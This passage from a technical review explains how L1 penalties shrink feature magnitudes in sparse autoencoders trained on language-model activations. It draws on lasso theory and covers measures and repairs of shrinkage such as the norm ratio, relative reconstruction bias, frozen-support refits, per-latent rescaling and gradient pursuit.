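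The more coefficients the lasso shrinks, the more signal it leaves unexplained, and irrelevant predictors can pick up that signal. Zhang compared the lasso, SCAD and MCP in an experiment with 300 observations and 200 predictors. At a standard penalty level, with 10 relevant predictors, the lasso found exactly the right set in 45% of 100 trials, SCAD in 71% and MCP in 77%. With 40 relevant predictors, the rates were 0%, 27% and 81%. Even at the penalty level that suited it best, the lasso's success rate with 40 relevant predictors was only 1%.

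### The oracle property and its assumptions

Statisticians often judge these methods against an imaginary oracle who knows in advance which coefficients are zero. A method has the oracle property if, as the sample grows, the probability that it selects exactly the right predictors tends to 1, and its estimates of their coefficients have the same limiting distribution as the oracle's, with no lasting bias and no extra variance. Fan and Li proved that SCAD has this property with a suitable penalty level, and conjectured that the lasso lacks it. Zou confirmed the conjecture and proved that the adaptive lasso has the property.

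The proofs assume that the predictors and their true coefficients stay fixed as the number of observations goes to infinity, and that no predictor is redundant. The penalty must also change with the sample size at the right rate. For SCAD, the theorem guarantees only that some local optimum has the property, and an algorithm might find a different one. Zhang's result for MCP allows far more predictors than observations, but it requires that no small group of predictors be close to redundant. Every nonzero coefficient must also exceed γ times the threshold by a margin that depends on the noise.

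This last requirement is important because the oracle comparison is misleading for weak coefficients. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, proved that if a method reliably sets the truly zero coefficients to zero in large samples, its worst-case squared error multiplied by the sample size grows without limit as the sample grows. The same quantity stays bounded for least squares. The worst cases are coefficients that are close to zero but not equal to it, which the method sets to zero. The oracle theorem remains true because this problem disappears for any fixed coefficient with enough data, but at every sample size the method does badly on some coefficients. In their simulations, the worst-case performance of SCAD relative to least squares got worse as the sample grew when they tuned it to be sparse.

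### Correcting the bias for confidence intervals

The lasso is poorly suited to producing a confidence interval for a single coefficient because its estimates are biased and many are exactly zero. Tibshirani's own approximate formula for the standard error gives a variance of zero for every coefficient that the lasso removes, which would imply perfect certainty about that coefficient's value.

Statisticians developed the debiased lasso in the early 2010s to deal with this. It adds a correction computed from the error that the lasso leaves:

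β_debiased = β_lasso + M Xᵀ(y − Xβ_lasso)

Here M is an approximate inverse of XᵀX. At the lasso solution, the dot product of the error with each selected predictor is exactly t in size, and M converts these dot products back into coefficients. With perpendicular predictors, M is the identity matrix, so the correction restores the t that the lasso took off the size of each selected coefficient. It also returns the removed coefficients to their raw values, so the inputs 0.4, 0.8 and 3 come out unchanged. Under suitable conditions, each corrected coefficient is approximately normally distributed around its true value, which gives a valid confidence interval. The corrected coefficients are no longer sparse, so the method is better suited to questions about particular coefficients than to describing y with a few predictors.

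### When shrinkage improves predictions

The shrinkage that causes this bias also lowers the estimate's variance. This can reduce the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose a coefficient is truly 1 and an unbiased estimate of it has a standard deviation of 2. The estimate's expected squared error is 4. Halving the estimate introduces a bias of 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation to 1, so the expected squared error falls to 1.25.

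Fan and Li were promoting a rival method, SCAD, but their simulations still show the effect. With 40 observations and a noise standard deviation of 3, the lasso's typical error was 63% of that of least squares, against 69% for SCAD with a = 3.7. When they reduced the standard deviation to 1, the lasso stayed at 63% while SCAD improved to 47%.

Hastie and colleagues ran a much larger comparison after another group had reported that best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso. Best subset selection tries to find the k predictors that fit best and does not shrink their coefficients. Hastie and colleagues suspected that the earlier simulations had used unrealistically clean data, so they varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true signal divided by that of the noise) from 0.05 to 6. Their problems ranged from 10 predictors with 100 observations to 1,000 predictors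 with 50 observations, with several coefficient patterns and levels of correlation. They tuned each method on separate validation data.

The lasso predicted better than best subset selection on noisy data, but worse on clean data. In one set of results, best subset selection overtook the lasso at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22 with 10 predictors and about 0.42 with 100. With 1,000 predictors, it often never overtook the lasso, although its solver had only three minutes per problem and might have done better with more time. At a ratio of 1, even a perfect model could explain only half the variance of the responses, and Hastie and colleagues regard explaining that much as rare for noisy observational data.

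The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly all cases, because φ was chosen using validation data and could be near 1 where shrinkage helped and lower where it hurt. It also often needed fewer predictors than the lasso. A lasso penalty strong enough to give a sparser solution shrank the coefficients too much to predict well, so the lasso needed a lighter penalty, which kept more predictors.

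### What changes when the dictionary is learned

Statisticians defend shrinkage on the grounds that y is noisy. An activation vector has no measurement error, because the researcher reads it directly from the model. The closest thing to noise is the part of the vector that the active latents cannot represent, such as features without a latent of their own. The defence therefore applies to an autoencoder only to the extent that fitting this part would distort the magnitudes. The large-sample theorems transfer even less directly, because each activation vector has a fixed number of entries, and each additional token adds new magnitudes to estimate rather than more observations of the old ones.

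Lasso theory also takes X as given, whereas an autoencoder learns its dictionary, the full set of decoder directions, under the same penalty that shrinks its magnitudes. Refitting a trained autoencoder can find the best magnitudes for those directions, which makes it useful for measuring shrinkage. But if training has merged two features into one direction, the refit will estimate the strength of the merged direction rather than of each feature. Changing the penalty during training could affect the directions as well, and researchers have tried penalties that flatten out in autoencoders for this reason.

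Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the lasso's solution can change too abruptly with its input for the autoencoder's one-step encoder to reproduce, particularly when decoder directions overlap heavily. They also consider the adaptive lasso's two stages impractical for a stream of tokens, so their autoencoder replaces the initial estimate with a running average of each latent's activation over many tokens.

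Zou's weights depend on how large a coefficient is in the dataset at hand, while weights based on a latent's running average activation also depend on how often it fires. A latent that reaches 5 on one token in a thousand averages 0.005, and one that reaches only 0.5 on one token in ten averages 0.05. If the weights are inversely proportional to the average, the stronger latent's penalty per unit of activation is ten times as large. A latent that is inactive early in training also receives a heavier penalty, which can make it less likely to recover. Chaudhry and colleagues cap the weights and start training with a uniform L1 penalty, then phase the weights in gradually.

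## How shrinkage is measured in a trained autoencoder

Researchers have to infer shrinkage from how the activation vector, its reconstruction and the latents' outputs relate to each other. They can't measure it directly, because nobody knows the correct magnitudes of a language model's latents to compare with the reported ones. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about what an autoencoder without shrinkage would produce.

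### The length of the reconstruction

The simplest measure is the norm ratio, the average length of the reconstruction divided by the average length of the activation vector. If all feature magnitudes are too small, the reconstruction should be too short. Wright and Sharkey used this ratio.

The norm ratio measures shrinkage correctly only if an unshrunk reconstruction would be as long as its input, which is false for any imperfect autoencoder. Suppose an activation vector of length 10 has a component of length 8 along the active latents and a perpendicular component of length 6 from features without a latent. A reconstruction with the correct magnitudes has length 8, so the norm ratio is 0.8 even without shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the general rule that the mean squared length of an unbiased reconstruction equals that of the input minus the mean squared error. An unbiased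 autoencoder that captures a share V of the squared length therefore has a norm ratio of √V.

Chaudhry and colleagues recorded a version of this measure in their 2026 work on feature starvation, their term for latents dying during training. Their "shrinkage ratio" compares the sums of the absolute entries of the two vectors instead of their lengths, and they interpret a value of 1 as meaning that the autoencoder preserved the signal's magnitude. On Pythia-70M, an autoencoder with 128 active latents, trained with no penalty on magnitudes, had a ratio of 0.954. It explained 90.4% of the variance, and the square root of 0.904 is 0.951. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure size differently, but incomplete reconstruction seems enough to explain the whole shortfall.

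For a plain L1 autoencoder with about 22 active latents, they report a magnitude loss of up to about 25%. If this figure comes from the same ratio, much of the loss may not be shrinkage. Their unpenalised autoencoders explained 68% of the variance with 16 active latents and 76% with 32, and unbiased reconstructions that explain this much variance would be 13% to 18% shorter than the original activations.

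The shrinkage ratio can also be close to 1 when reconstruction is poor. In one synthetic test, Chaudhry and colleagues built 1,024 directions that share a large common component and made each input from 16 of them. An autoencoder had a shrinkage ratio of 0.996 although it explained only 47% of the variance and 97.7% of its latents were dead. With their settings, about 99% of each input's squared length comes from a part that is the same for every input. By reproducing that part, an autoencoder can get the length almost exactly right and still miss half of what distinguishes one input from another.

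### Relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a measure that separates shrinkage from incomplete reconstruction. The relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number that minimizes the mean squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. No overall rescaling would help if γ is 1, while a value below 1 means the reconstructions are too short for the directions in which they point.

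The formula needs four averages over the dataset:

- N, the squared length of the input x
- R, the squared length of the reconstruction x̂
- C, the dot product of x̂ and x
- E, the squared error

Multiplying every reconstruction by s changes the mean squared error to

s²R − 2sC + N

This is lowest at s = C/R. Dividing by γ is the same as multiplying by s, so

γ = R/C

Training code rarely records C, but setting s = 1 in the expression above gives E = R − 2C + N. Solving for C and substituting gives

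γ = 2R / (R + N − E)

All three quantities on the right are easy to track during training. Sam Marks pointed out an error in this derivation in an earlier version of the paper, so γ values from that version are not exactly comparable with later ones.

Two autoencoders can have the same norm ratio and different values of γ:

| | Autoencoder A | Autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared input length, N | 100 | 100 |
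| Mean squared output length, R | 64 | 64 |
| Mean squared error, E | 36 | 20 |
| Norm ratio, √(R/N) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| γ | 1 | 0.89 |
| Error after the best rescaling | 36 | 19 |

γ equals the norm ratio divided by the cosine of the angle between output and input, where the cosine is computed from the dataset averages as C/√(RN). The cosine is 0.8 for autoencoder A and 0.9 for autoencoder B. A's outputs are short because they miss part of the input, and lengthening them would only add error. B's outputs point closer to the inputs, so they should be longer than they are.

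Rescaling B's reconstructions lowers the error only from 20 to 19. In general, rescaling reduces the error by R(1/γ − 1)², which is small when γ is near 1 because the error is nearly flat around its minimum. A bias of 11% in length can therefore account for only 5% of the squared error. The remaining 19 units have other causes, including errors in individual magnitudes that rescaling by a common factor cannot correct.

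The result depends on which vector is rescaled. Rescaling the input to best match the output gives a factor of C/N, which is 0.64 for A and 0.72 for B, so the unbiased autoencoder would look worse than the shrunk one.

### Why the penalty pushes γ below 1

A short calculation connects γ to the L1 penalty. Multiplying all of a ReLU encoder's weights and biases by s multiplies every activation magnitude by s and leaves the support unchanged. Once training has fully converged, no small change of this kind can lower the loss. Training also sets the constant c so that the average error vector is zero. With the standard loss, these two conditions give

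1/γ = 1 + λS/(2R)

where S is the average sum of the magnitudes. For a single latent with c = 0 and a constant true strength g, this reduces to γ = (g − λ/2)/g, the fraction of its strength that the latent keeps.

Since λ, S and R are positive, γ is below 1 for every converged L1 autoencoder, even one in which the penalty has inflated some individual latents. Any autoencoder trained to convergence on squared error alone (λ = 0) has a γ of exactly 1, so a value of 1 is weak evidence that the individual magnitudes are right. These results apply to the training data at full convergence, and real training runs stop before that point.

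### Values in trained autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with a range of penalties on GELU-1L, a language model with one layer, and on the larger Pythia-2.8B. On GELU-1L, γ was below 1 and fell as λ rose. Pythia-2.8B showed the same general pattern, while their own gated design stayed close to 1 on both models. The following values are for ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B, with L0 in brackets:

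| Part of the model | Lightest penalty | Middle penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 12 | 0.848 (75) | 0.802 (24) | 0.780 (16) |
| MLP output, layer 12 | 0.932 (78) | 0.909 (28) | 0.883 (16) |
| Residual stream, layer 4 | 0.983 (79) | 0.974 (28) | 0.966 (16) |
| Residual stream, layer 12 | 0.951 (129) | 0.979 (52) | 0.960 (25) |

With about 16 active latents, reconstructions of the attention output would have to be 28% longer to minimise the error, while those of the residual stream at layer 4 would have to be only 3.5% longer. Shrinkage therefore varies too much for a single figure to describe L1 autoencoders in general. The trend with λ is also less regular in the residual stream, where the smallest of the three penalties gave the lowest γ at layer 12.

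In the attention output of layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ fell from 0.895 to 0.715, with one small reversal, as the penalty rose and L0 fell from 330 to 11. The trend was much less orderly in the residual stream. Several autoencoders there had γ well above 1, which would mean that their reconstructions were too long, and one reached 2.18. An L1 penalty cannot produce such a value in a converged autoencoder, so something else must have gone wrong. Nearly all the ReLU autoencoders with γ above 1.1 had fewer than a quarter of their latents alive, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe latent death in their runs as unpredictable.

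Whenever γ exceeds 2, as with the value of 2.18, the mean squared error is larger than it would be if the autoencoder output only zeros. Yet this autoencoder had a loss recovered of 96%. This may be because a few extremely long activation vectors dominated the averages. Because γ is a ratio of averages of squares, a token whose vector is 100 times as long as usual counts 10,000 times as much.

### What a single number leaves out

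The same weighting applies to latents, so γ mostly reflects shrinkage in the strong ones. Suppose two latents fire equally often but never together, with true strengths of 10 and 1, and the penalty reduces each by 0.5. Then γ for the pair is 0.95, even though the weak latent keeps only half its strength. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the true strengths are 10 and 2 but the latents activate at 10.1 and 1, γ is 1 to three decimal places, although the second latent has lost half its strength.

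The decoder's constant vector c can hide shrinkage too. It forms part of every reconstruction, and the penalty does not apply to it. Suppose c has length 30, and the latents, which point in a perpendicular direction, contribute 8 where they should contribute 10. With c included,

γ = (900 + 64) / (900 + 80) = 0.98

γ is 64/80 = 0.8 when measured on the latents' contribution alone. Subtracting c from both the input and the reconstruction before computing γ removes the effect of c. A large constant component might be one reason residual-stream values are so close to 1, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

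### Refitting on a frozen support

A refit estimates the shortfall for every active latent on every token. One runs the encoder, records which latents are active, and discards their magnitudes. One then searches for the non-negative magnitudes that give the smallest squared error, keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed. OpenAI researchers used this test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They searched with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the magnitudes to lower the error and sets any negative ones to zero.

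The direction in which the search changes the magnitudes is better evidence of shrinkage than a fall in the error. If a penalty has shrunk the magnitudes, the search should raise them on average, whereas if the encoder's errors are unsystematic, it should raise some and lower others by similar amounts. The error can fall even without shrinkage, because a complete search includes the encoder's own magnitudes and so can never do worse than they did, and a one-step encoder usually leaves some room for improvement.

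The OpenAI team compared ReLU autoencoders with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and have no L1 penalty. The refit tended to raise magnitudes in the ReLU autoencoders. In the TopK autoencoders, it made smaller changes and did not tend to raise or lower magnitudes. It noticeably reduced reconstruction error and improved the language model's next-token predictions in both types. The comparison is stronger evidence than γ alone because the TopK autoencoders serve as a control. If the refit tended to raise magnitudes for a reason unrelated to the penalty, it should have raised them in the TopK autoencoders too.

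The refit closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two types of autoencoder. It found the best magnitudes possible with the ReLU autoencoders' active latents and decoders held fixed, so the rest of the gap must come from which latents fired or from the directions they had learned.

To test the decoder's directions more directly, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoder and used gradient pursuit, an iterative search, to choose both the latents and their magnitudes. With 10 active latents allowed, a decoder from an autoencoder that averaged about 100 active latents during training gave better results than one trained to use about 10. They caution that this may be partly an artefact, since L0, the number of active latents, includes many very weak activations. If the result is real, a heavy penalty also damages the decoder, and a refit cannot reveal this damage.

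### What can mislead a refit

A refit adjusts magnitudes to reduce all reconstruction error, including error that shrinkage didn't cause. Suppose one latent is active with the correct magnitude, and the input also contains a feature of strength 5 that the autoencoder has no latent for. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.2, the refit raises the active latent's magnitude by 1 to cover part of the missing feature, which makes the correct original value look too low. Such errors would average out if missing features overlapped with active latents at random. But related features may tend to occur together and have similar directions, and the refit would then overstate shrinkage. A TopK control helps only to the extent that it misses features similar to those the L1 autoencoder misses.

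Requiring magnitudes to be non-negative also biases the refit upward for weak latents. Suppose a latent has a magnitude of 0.1, and an unrestricted refit would change it to 0.5 on half the tokens and to −0.3 on the other half. The average would stay at 0.1, but replacing the negative values with zero raises it to 0.25. ReLU autoencoders tend to have many weakly active latents, so this bias could account for some of the rise that the OpenAI team observed in them but not in TopK autoencoders.

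Other errors make a refit understate shrinkage. The constant c can take over some of the work of a latent that fires often. If a latent is active on a share p of tokens with a constant strength, and c is free to adjust, the best combination has the latent falling short by

(λ/2) / (1 − p)

and c supplying a share p of the shortfall on every token. For a latent active on half of all tokens, the true shortfall is λ, twice the usual amount. A refit that keeps c fixed restores only λ/2 of it. For a latent active on 1% of tokens the difference is negligible, so the problem mainly concerns high-frequency latents.

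The result also depends on the averaging method. If the penalty lowers two latents with true strengths of 10 and 1 by 0.5 each, a perfect refit raises the first by about 5% and the second by 100%. The mean of the two percentages is about 53%, but the total magnitude rises by only 10%. A reported percentage is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind of average it is.

### A refit in eight dimensions

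In July 2026, Bal repeated the refit test on a synthetic model that trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is absent from an input with probability 0.95 and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The training loss gives later features less weight, and the model learned to represent 22 of the 32 features and drop the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional vectors and refitted the latents' magnitudes on 5,000 held-out examples.

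| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean change in active magnitudes | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The magnitudes changed as the theory predicts. In the TopK row, the refit removed almost two thirds of the error but did not change the average magnitude, so a fall in error is weak evidence of shrinkage.

The small space probably accounts for much of both reductions. Four active directions span half of an eight-dimensional space, so refitting four magnitudes can remove about half of a randomly oriented error, as long as none of them reaches zero. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, refitting 20 active latents could remove only about 4% of such an error. The autoencoders also had spare latents, since they used about four to represent an input that contains 1.6 features on average.

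In OpenAI's experiment, the refit closed only part of the gap between the L1 and TopK autoencoders, but in the toy model it may have put L1 ahead. Across three training runs, the toy model's mean error before refitting was 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the reductions in the table apply to these averages, the refit lowers the errors to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, respectively. The toy result therefore supports the claim about the direction of the bias, but it is a poor guide to how much of an L1 autoencoder's disadvantage comes from magnitudes alone.

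Bal describes the numbers as calibration points for an easy case and does not report how much the refit results vary across training runs. The test also did not use the true feature strengths, although knowing them is the main advantage of synthetic data. It compared the reported magnitudes with the best fit under the learned decoder. Comparing the refit with the true strengths could have shown how well it substitutes for them.

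## What rescaling a trained autoencoder recovers

A refit is a useful diagnostic, but running an autoencoder this way takes a lot of computation because every token needs its own least-squares problem. Learning one correction per latent and applying it to every input takes less. Wright and Sharkey tried this in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* on all six layers of Pythia-70M. Their corrections noticeably increased the norms of the reconstructions but removed less than a tenth of the squared error.

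### One scale per latent

Wright and Sharkey trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each layer. Tokens activated an average of 13 to 81 latents, depending on the layer. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the activation vectors in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the last layer.

They then placed a factor sᵢ for each latent between the encoder and the decoder:

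x̂ = c + s₁f₁d₁ + s₂f₂d₂ + … + sₘfₘdₘ

They trained these factors on squared error alone, with no sparsity penalty. A positive factor changes a latent's magnitude but not whether it fires, so the support stays the same. Some variants also trained the constant c and the decoder directions. As a control, they continued the original training for the same number of tokens. Averaged over the six layers, the results were:

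| What they trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder and loss (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scales only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scales and c | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales, c and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The perplexity gap is how much perplexity, the exponential of the language model's loss, rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector. The control hardly improved, so extra training time did not cause the gains.

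Three other variants trained part of the encoder, and all of them became much less sparse, even when only the encoder's biases could change. Without a sparsity penalty, an encoder can usually reduce the reconstruction error by letting more latents fire. This kind of fine-tuning therefore has to keep the encoder fixed, so it can't correct any mistakes in which latents fire.

The most successful variant gave these results for each layer:

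| Layer | Norm ratio before | Norm ratio after | Reduction in squared error | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 3% | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 5% | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 12% | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 10% | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 10% | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 12% | 73.2 | 61.3 |

The unmodified model's perplexity on this text was about 38, so three quarters of the gap remained after rescaling. Measured in loss, the recovery is smaller, a little under a fifth of the gap, because perplexity grows exponentially with loss.

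The last layer's norm ratio showed almost no shrinkage, yet fine-tuning closed about a third of its perplexity gap, more than in any other layer. A large constant component can hide shrinkage from the norm ratio, so the layer's latents may still have been too weak. The improvement may also have come from the retrained decoder directions, which turned by about 11 degrees on average in the autoencoders that Wright and Sharkey examined. The per-layer figures do not separate the two effects.

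### Scaling up or adding back a constant

A reader of the post asked why Wright and Sharkey had not simply added back the constant that the penalty subtracts. In theory, rescaling is the wrong correction for a latent whose strength varies. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on half of its tokens and 10 on the other half, and the penalty lowers both by 0.5, so the latent outputs 0.5 and 9.5. Restoring the weaker output takes a factor of 2, and restoring the stronger one takes a factor of 1.05. The best single factor is about 1.06, which raises the weaker output only to 0.53.

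Adding 0.5 would correct both values, but it would also raise every accidental activation by 0.5, so a latent that wrongly fires at 0.05 would output 0.55. The right constant also depends on which other latents are active, because overlap between their directions changes how much each activation shrinks. A learned shift can at least find the best compromise for each latent.

### Strength and frequency

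The scales that training chose provide a test of the theory. If the penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent, weak latents need larger factors than strong ones, and how often a latent fires should make no difference. Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions at layer 5, after excluding latents that almost never fired, and saw similar results at other layers. The table shows the correlations with the logarithms of average strength and of frequency:

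| Change after fine-tuning | Strength | Frequency | Strength, holding frequency fixed | Frequency, holding strength fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor | −0.71 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| Amount added to the average activation | −0.08 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

As the theory predicts, weak latents needed larger rescaling factors, and the amount added was almost unrelated to a latent's strength. However, the amount added was moderately correlated with strength when firing frequency was held fixed. Contrary to the theory's prediction, latents that fired often needed more correction, whether measured by the factor or by the amount added.

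The constant c could explain a small part of this, since it supplies some of the output that frequently firing latents would otherwise contribute. But the average live latent at layer 5 fired on only about 2.5% of tokens, and at that rate the constant increases the shortfall by less than 3%. The effect matters only for the latents that fire most often.

### Regression dilution

Wright and Sharkey also discuss regression dilution, a cause of small activations that is unrelated to the penalty. Regression dilution is the tendency of a regression to underestimate a slope when its input is noisy. An encoder's inputs are noisy because decoder directions overlap, so its estimate of one feature includes a little of every other feature that is present.

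Suppose the encoder reads z = g + u, where g is the feature's strength and u is interference that averages zero and is unrelated to g. The multiple of z that best predicts g is

E[g²] / (E[g²] + E[u²])

where E denotes an average over tokens. If E[g²] is 1 and E[u²] is 0.25, the best multiple is 0.8, so the latent reports 80% of the true strength on average. Multiplying its output by 1.25 would correct that average but would also amplify the interference, raising the squared error from 0.20 to 0.25. Fine-tuning on squared error would therefore leave the latent as it is. The relative reconstruction bias γ would be 1, so this measure would not reveal the problem either.

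Dilution should be worse for rare features, because g is zero on most tokens while the interference continues. Wright and Sharkey still expected the learned scales to be unrelated to feature frequency, because they reasoned that a decoder-side correction could not repair dilution.

However, the same interference could affect the scales indirectly. If a latent outputs 1.5 when the correct magnitude is 2, the best scale is 1.33. If a quarter of the latent's activations are accidental, with an output of 1 where the correct value is 0, the best scale falls to 1.16. If rare latents had a higher share of accidental activations, they would therefore get smaller scales, and scale would correlate positively with frequency. This would fit the data, but Wright and Sharkey did not test it, and the frequency effect remains unexplained. If this explanation is right, the learned scales understate how much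 the penalty shrinks rare latents.

### Correcting the magnitudes alone

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a similar correction to test how much of their gated autoencoder's advantage came from removing shrinkage. The gated design uses one path to decide which latents fire and another to estimate their magnitudes. As a control, they froze a trained L1 autoencoder for GELU-1L and learned a scale and a shift for each latent's pre-ReLU value. The original encoder still decided which latents fired.

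Rescaling removed the measured shrinkage, but loss recovered at a given L0 improved only a little and stayed well below the gated autoencoder's. The rescaled autoencoder had the same architecture as the gated one, so the gap must come from what each had learned. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated training finds better encoder and decoder directions.

The control also kept the L1 autoencoder's firing thresholds, so directions may not account for the whole gap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that easily pruning the L1 autoencoder's many weakly active latents, which inflate its L0, might close some of it.

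### Replacing the encoder with a search

If the encoder selects the wrong latents, another option is to discard it. In April 2024, Lewis Smith described this approach in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* under the name inference-time optimisation. It keeps the trained decoder and searches for the best latents and magnitudes for each activation vector. Smith used an existing algorithm called gradient pursuit, which starts with every magnitude at zero and repeats four steps:

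1. Compute the current reconstruction error r.
2. Take the dot product of r with every decoder direction, and add the latent with the largest one to the active set.
3. Change the magnitudes of all active latents in proportion to their dot products with r.
4. Set any negative magnitudes to zero.

The number of rounds limits how many latents can be active. In step 3, let u be the list of dot products, with zeros for inactive latents, and let v = Du be the resulting change in the reconstruction. The step size that lowers the squared error most is (v·r)/(v·v).

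In the earlier example of two directions with cosine 0.5 and correct magnitudes of 3 and 5, the dot products with the activation are 5.5 and 6.5. The first round selects the second latent and sets it to 6.5, and the second round sets the first latent to 2.25. Any later rounds adjust both magnitudes. A related algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, solves the least-squares problem exactly in every round and would reach 3 and 5 after two rounds. Smith chose gradient pursuit because it needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors handle well.

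On a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders did at the same L0. It performed very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a powerful search algorithm cannot compensate for a dictionary of meaningless directions.

A commenter suspected that most of the gain from gradient pursuit came from uninterpretable adjustments to weak activations. The Google DeepMind team replied that they had tried two less drastic repairs, one that learned a scale to correct shrinkage and one that kept the encoder's top k latents and optimised only their magnitudes. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, which suggests that it also selects latents that reconstruct the activation better. The reply gives no figures, so it does not show how much of the gain came from selection.

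Smith also compared the activations that the encoder and gradient pursuit gave for a single latent, in an autoencoder with an L0 of about 40. The two methods' values were highly correlated where the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations barely correlated. If this latent is typical, a rescaled encoder should be fairly reliable for strong activations, while weak ones depend heavily on the method. Smith did not know whether the weak activations were mostly noise or whether the two methods detect weak features differently.

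A better reconstruction may not describe the language model better. The model has no obvious way to run an iterative search on its own activations, so a search such as gradient pursuit may find combinations of latents that the model does not use. Smith inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but the team had not run a systematic blind comparison and did not recommend routinely replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit.

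Speed is another obstacle. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the encoder's single step as amortised inference, because most of the computation happens during training. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the tradeoff between speed and accuracy for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents. In the sparsest design it reports, the encoder selected about 82% of the same latents as orthogonal matching pursuit. Recomputing the magnitudes lowered the relative error by 0.024 and made inference 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dense decoder, orthogonal matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

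### What remains after the magnitudes are right

Rescaling and search both leave the decoder unchanged. The damage the L1 penalty does to the decoder seems to depend on the penalty's weight. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on each decoder, the best L1 decoder (from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99) did almost as well as the best gated decoder (from one with an L0 of about 20). A light penalty can therefore produce good directions, but the encoder trained with it activates many more latents than a researcher would want to read.

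Bal's toy model shows the damage from a heavier penalty. Bal counted a feature as matched if a decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with the true one. With about four active latents, the TopK autoencoder matched all 22 features that the model represents in every training run, while the L1 autoencoder matched 77% of them on average. The refit removed most of the squared error but could not supply the missing directions. With around nine active latents, both types matched only roughly a quarter of the features.

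*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reaches a similar result on synthetic data by replacing the encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm for L1-penalised problems. FISTA with the autoencoder's dictionary still performed worse than a method that also used FISTA to learn the dictionary. The comparison covers several types of autoencoder, so the L1 penalty is not the only possible reason for a poor dictionary.

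Wrong magnitudes are thus the easiest part of the damage to repair. Learning a scale and shift for each latent can remove the average bias in minutes of extra training on a small model, but it doesn't change the penalty's effects on which latents are used or on their directions.

### Refitting newer autoencoders

More recent work has applied similar repairs to autoencoders that already avoid most shrinkage. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied released autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that had no penalty on magnitude. A linear function of the activation vector predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in their reconstruction errors, and a separate check showed that the function was not mainly reversing shrinkage. Gradient pursuit increased the variance the autoencoders explained but only slightly reduced the part of the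 error that no linear function could predict.

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) briefly fine-tuned existing autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. A rank-2 adapter, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to two independent directions, achieved more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Karvonen infers that much of the reconstruction error has a simple cause. General shrinkage is probably not that cause, because lengthening every decoder direction, even by the same factor, would require a change of much higher rank.

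Refitting can also change the result of an experiment on the language model. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) refitted released autoencoders for Gemma and Llama without activating any new latents. They used pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are", and copied the contribution of a few latents from one sentence to the other. With the encoder's magnitudes, Llama switched to the other sentence's answer on 175 of 304 inputs. With the refitted magnitudes, it no longer switched on 11 of those inputs and switched on one new input, even when both edits were rescaled to the same total length.

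When Zhang and colleagues instead rescaled each refitted edit to change the model's next-word probabilities by the same overall amount, all the decisions matched. On a smaller set of sentences about gender, the refitted edits pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, but their lengths were distributed differently across tokens, which a single overall scale cannot reproduce. Zhang and colleagues do not treat agreement with the encoder as evidence of correctness, so the comparison shows only that the choice of magnitudes matters.

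*Beyond SAEs* (2026) moves the refit into training, where it can affect the decoder directions. The method selects each input's active latents using FISTA with an L1 penalty, refits their magnitudes without the penalty, and then updates the decoder. The decoder update therefore uses magnitudes that the penalty has not shrunk. The penalty still determines which latents are active, so a feature too weak to pass its threshold contributes nothing to the update.

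## Effects on steering, ablation and attribution

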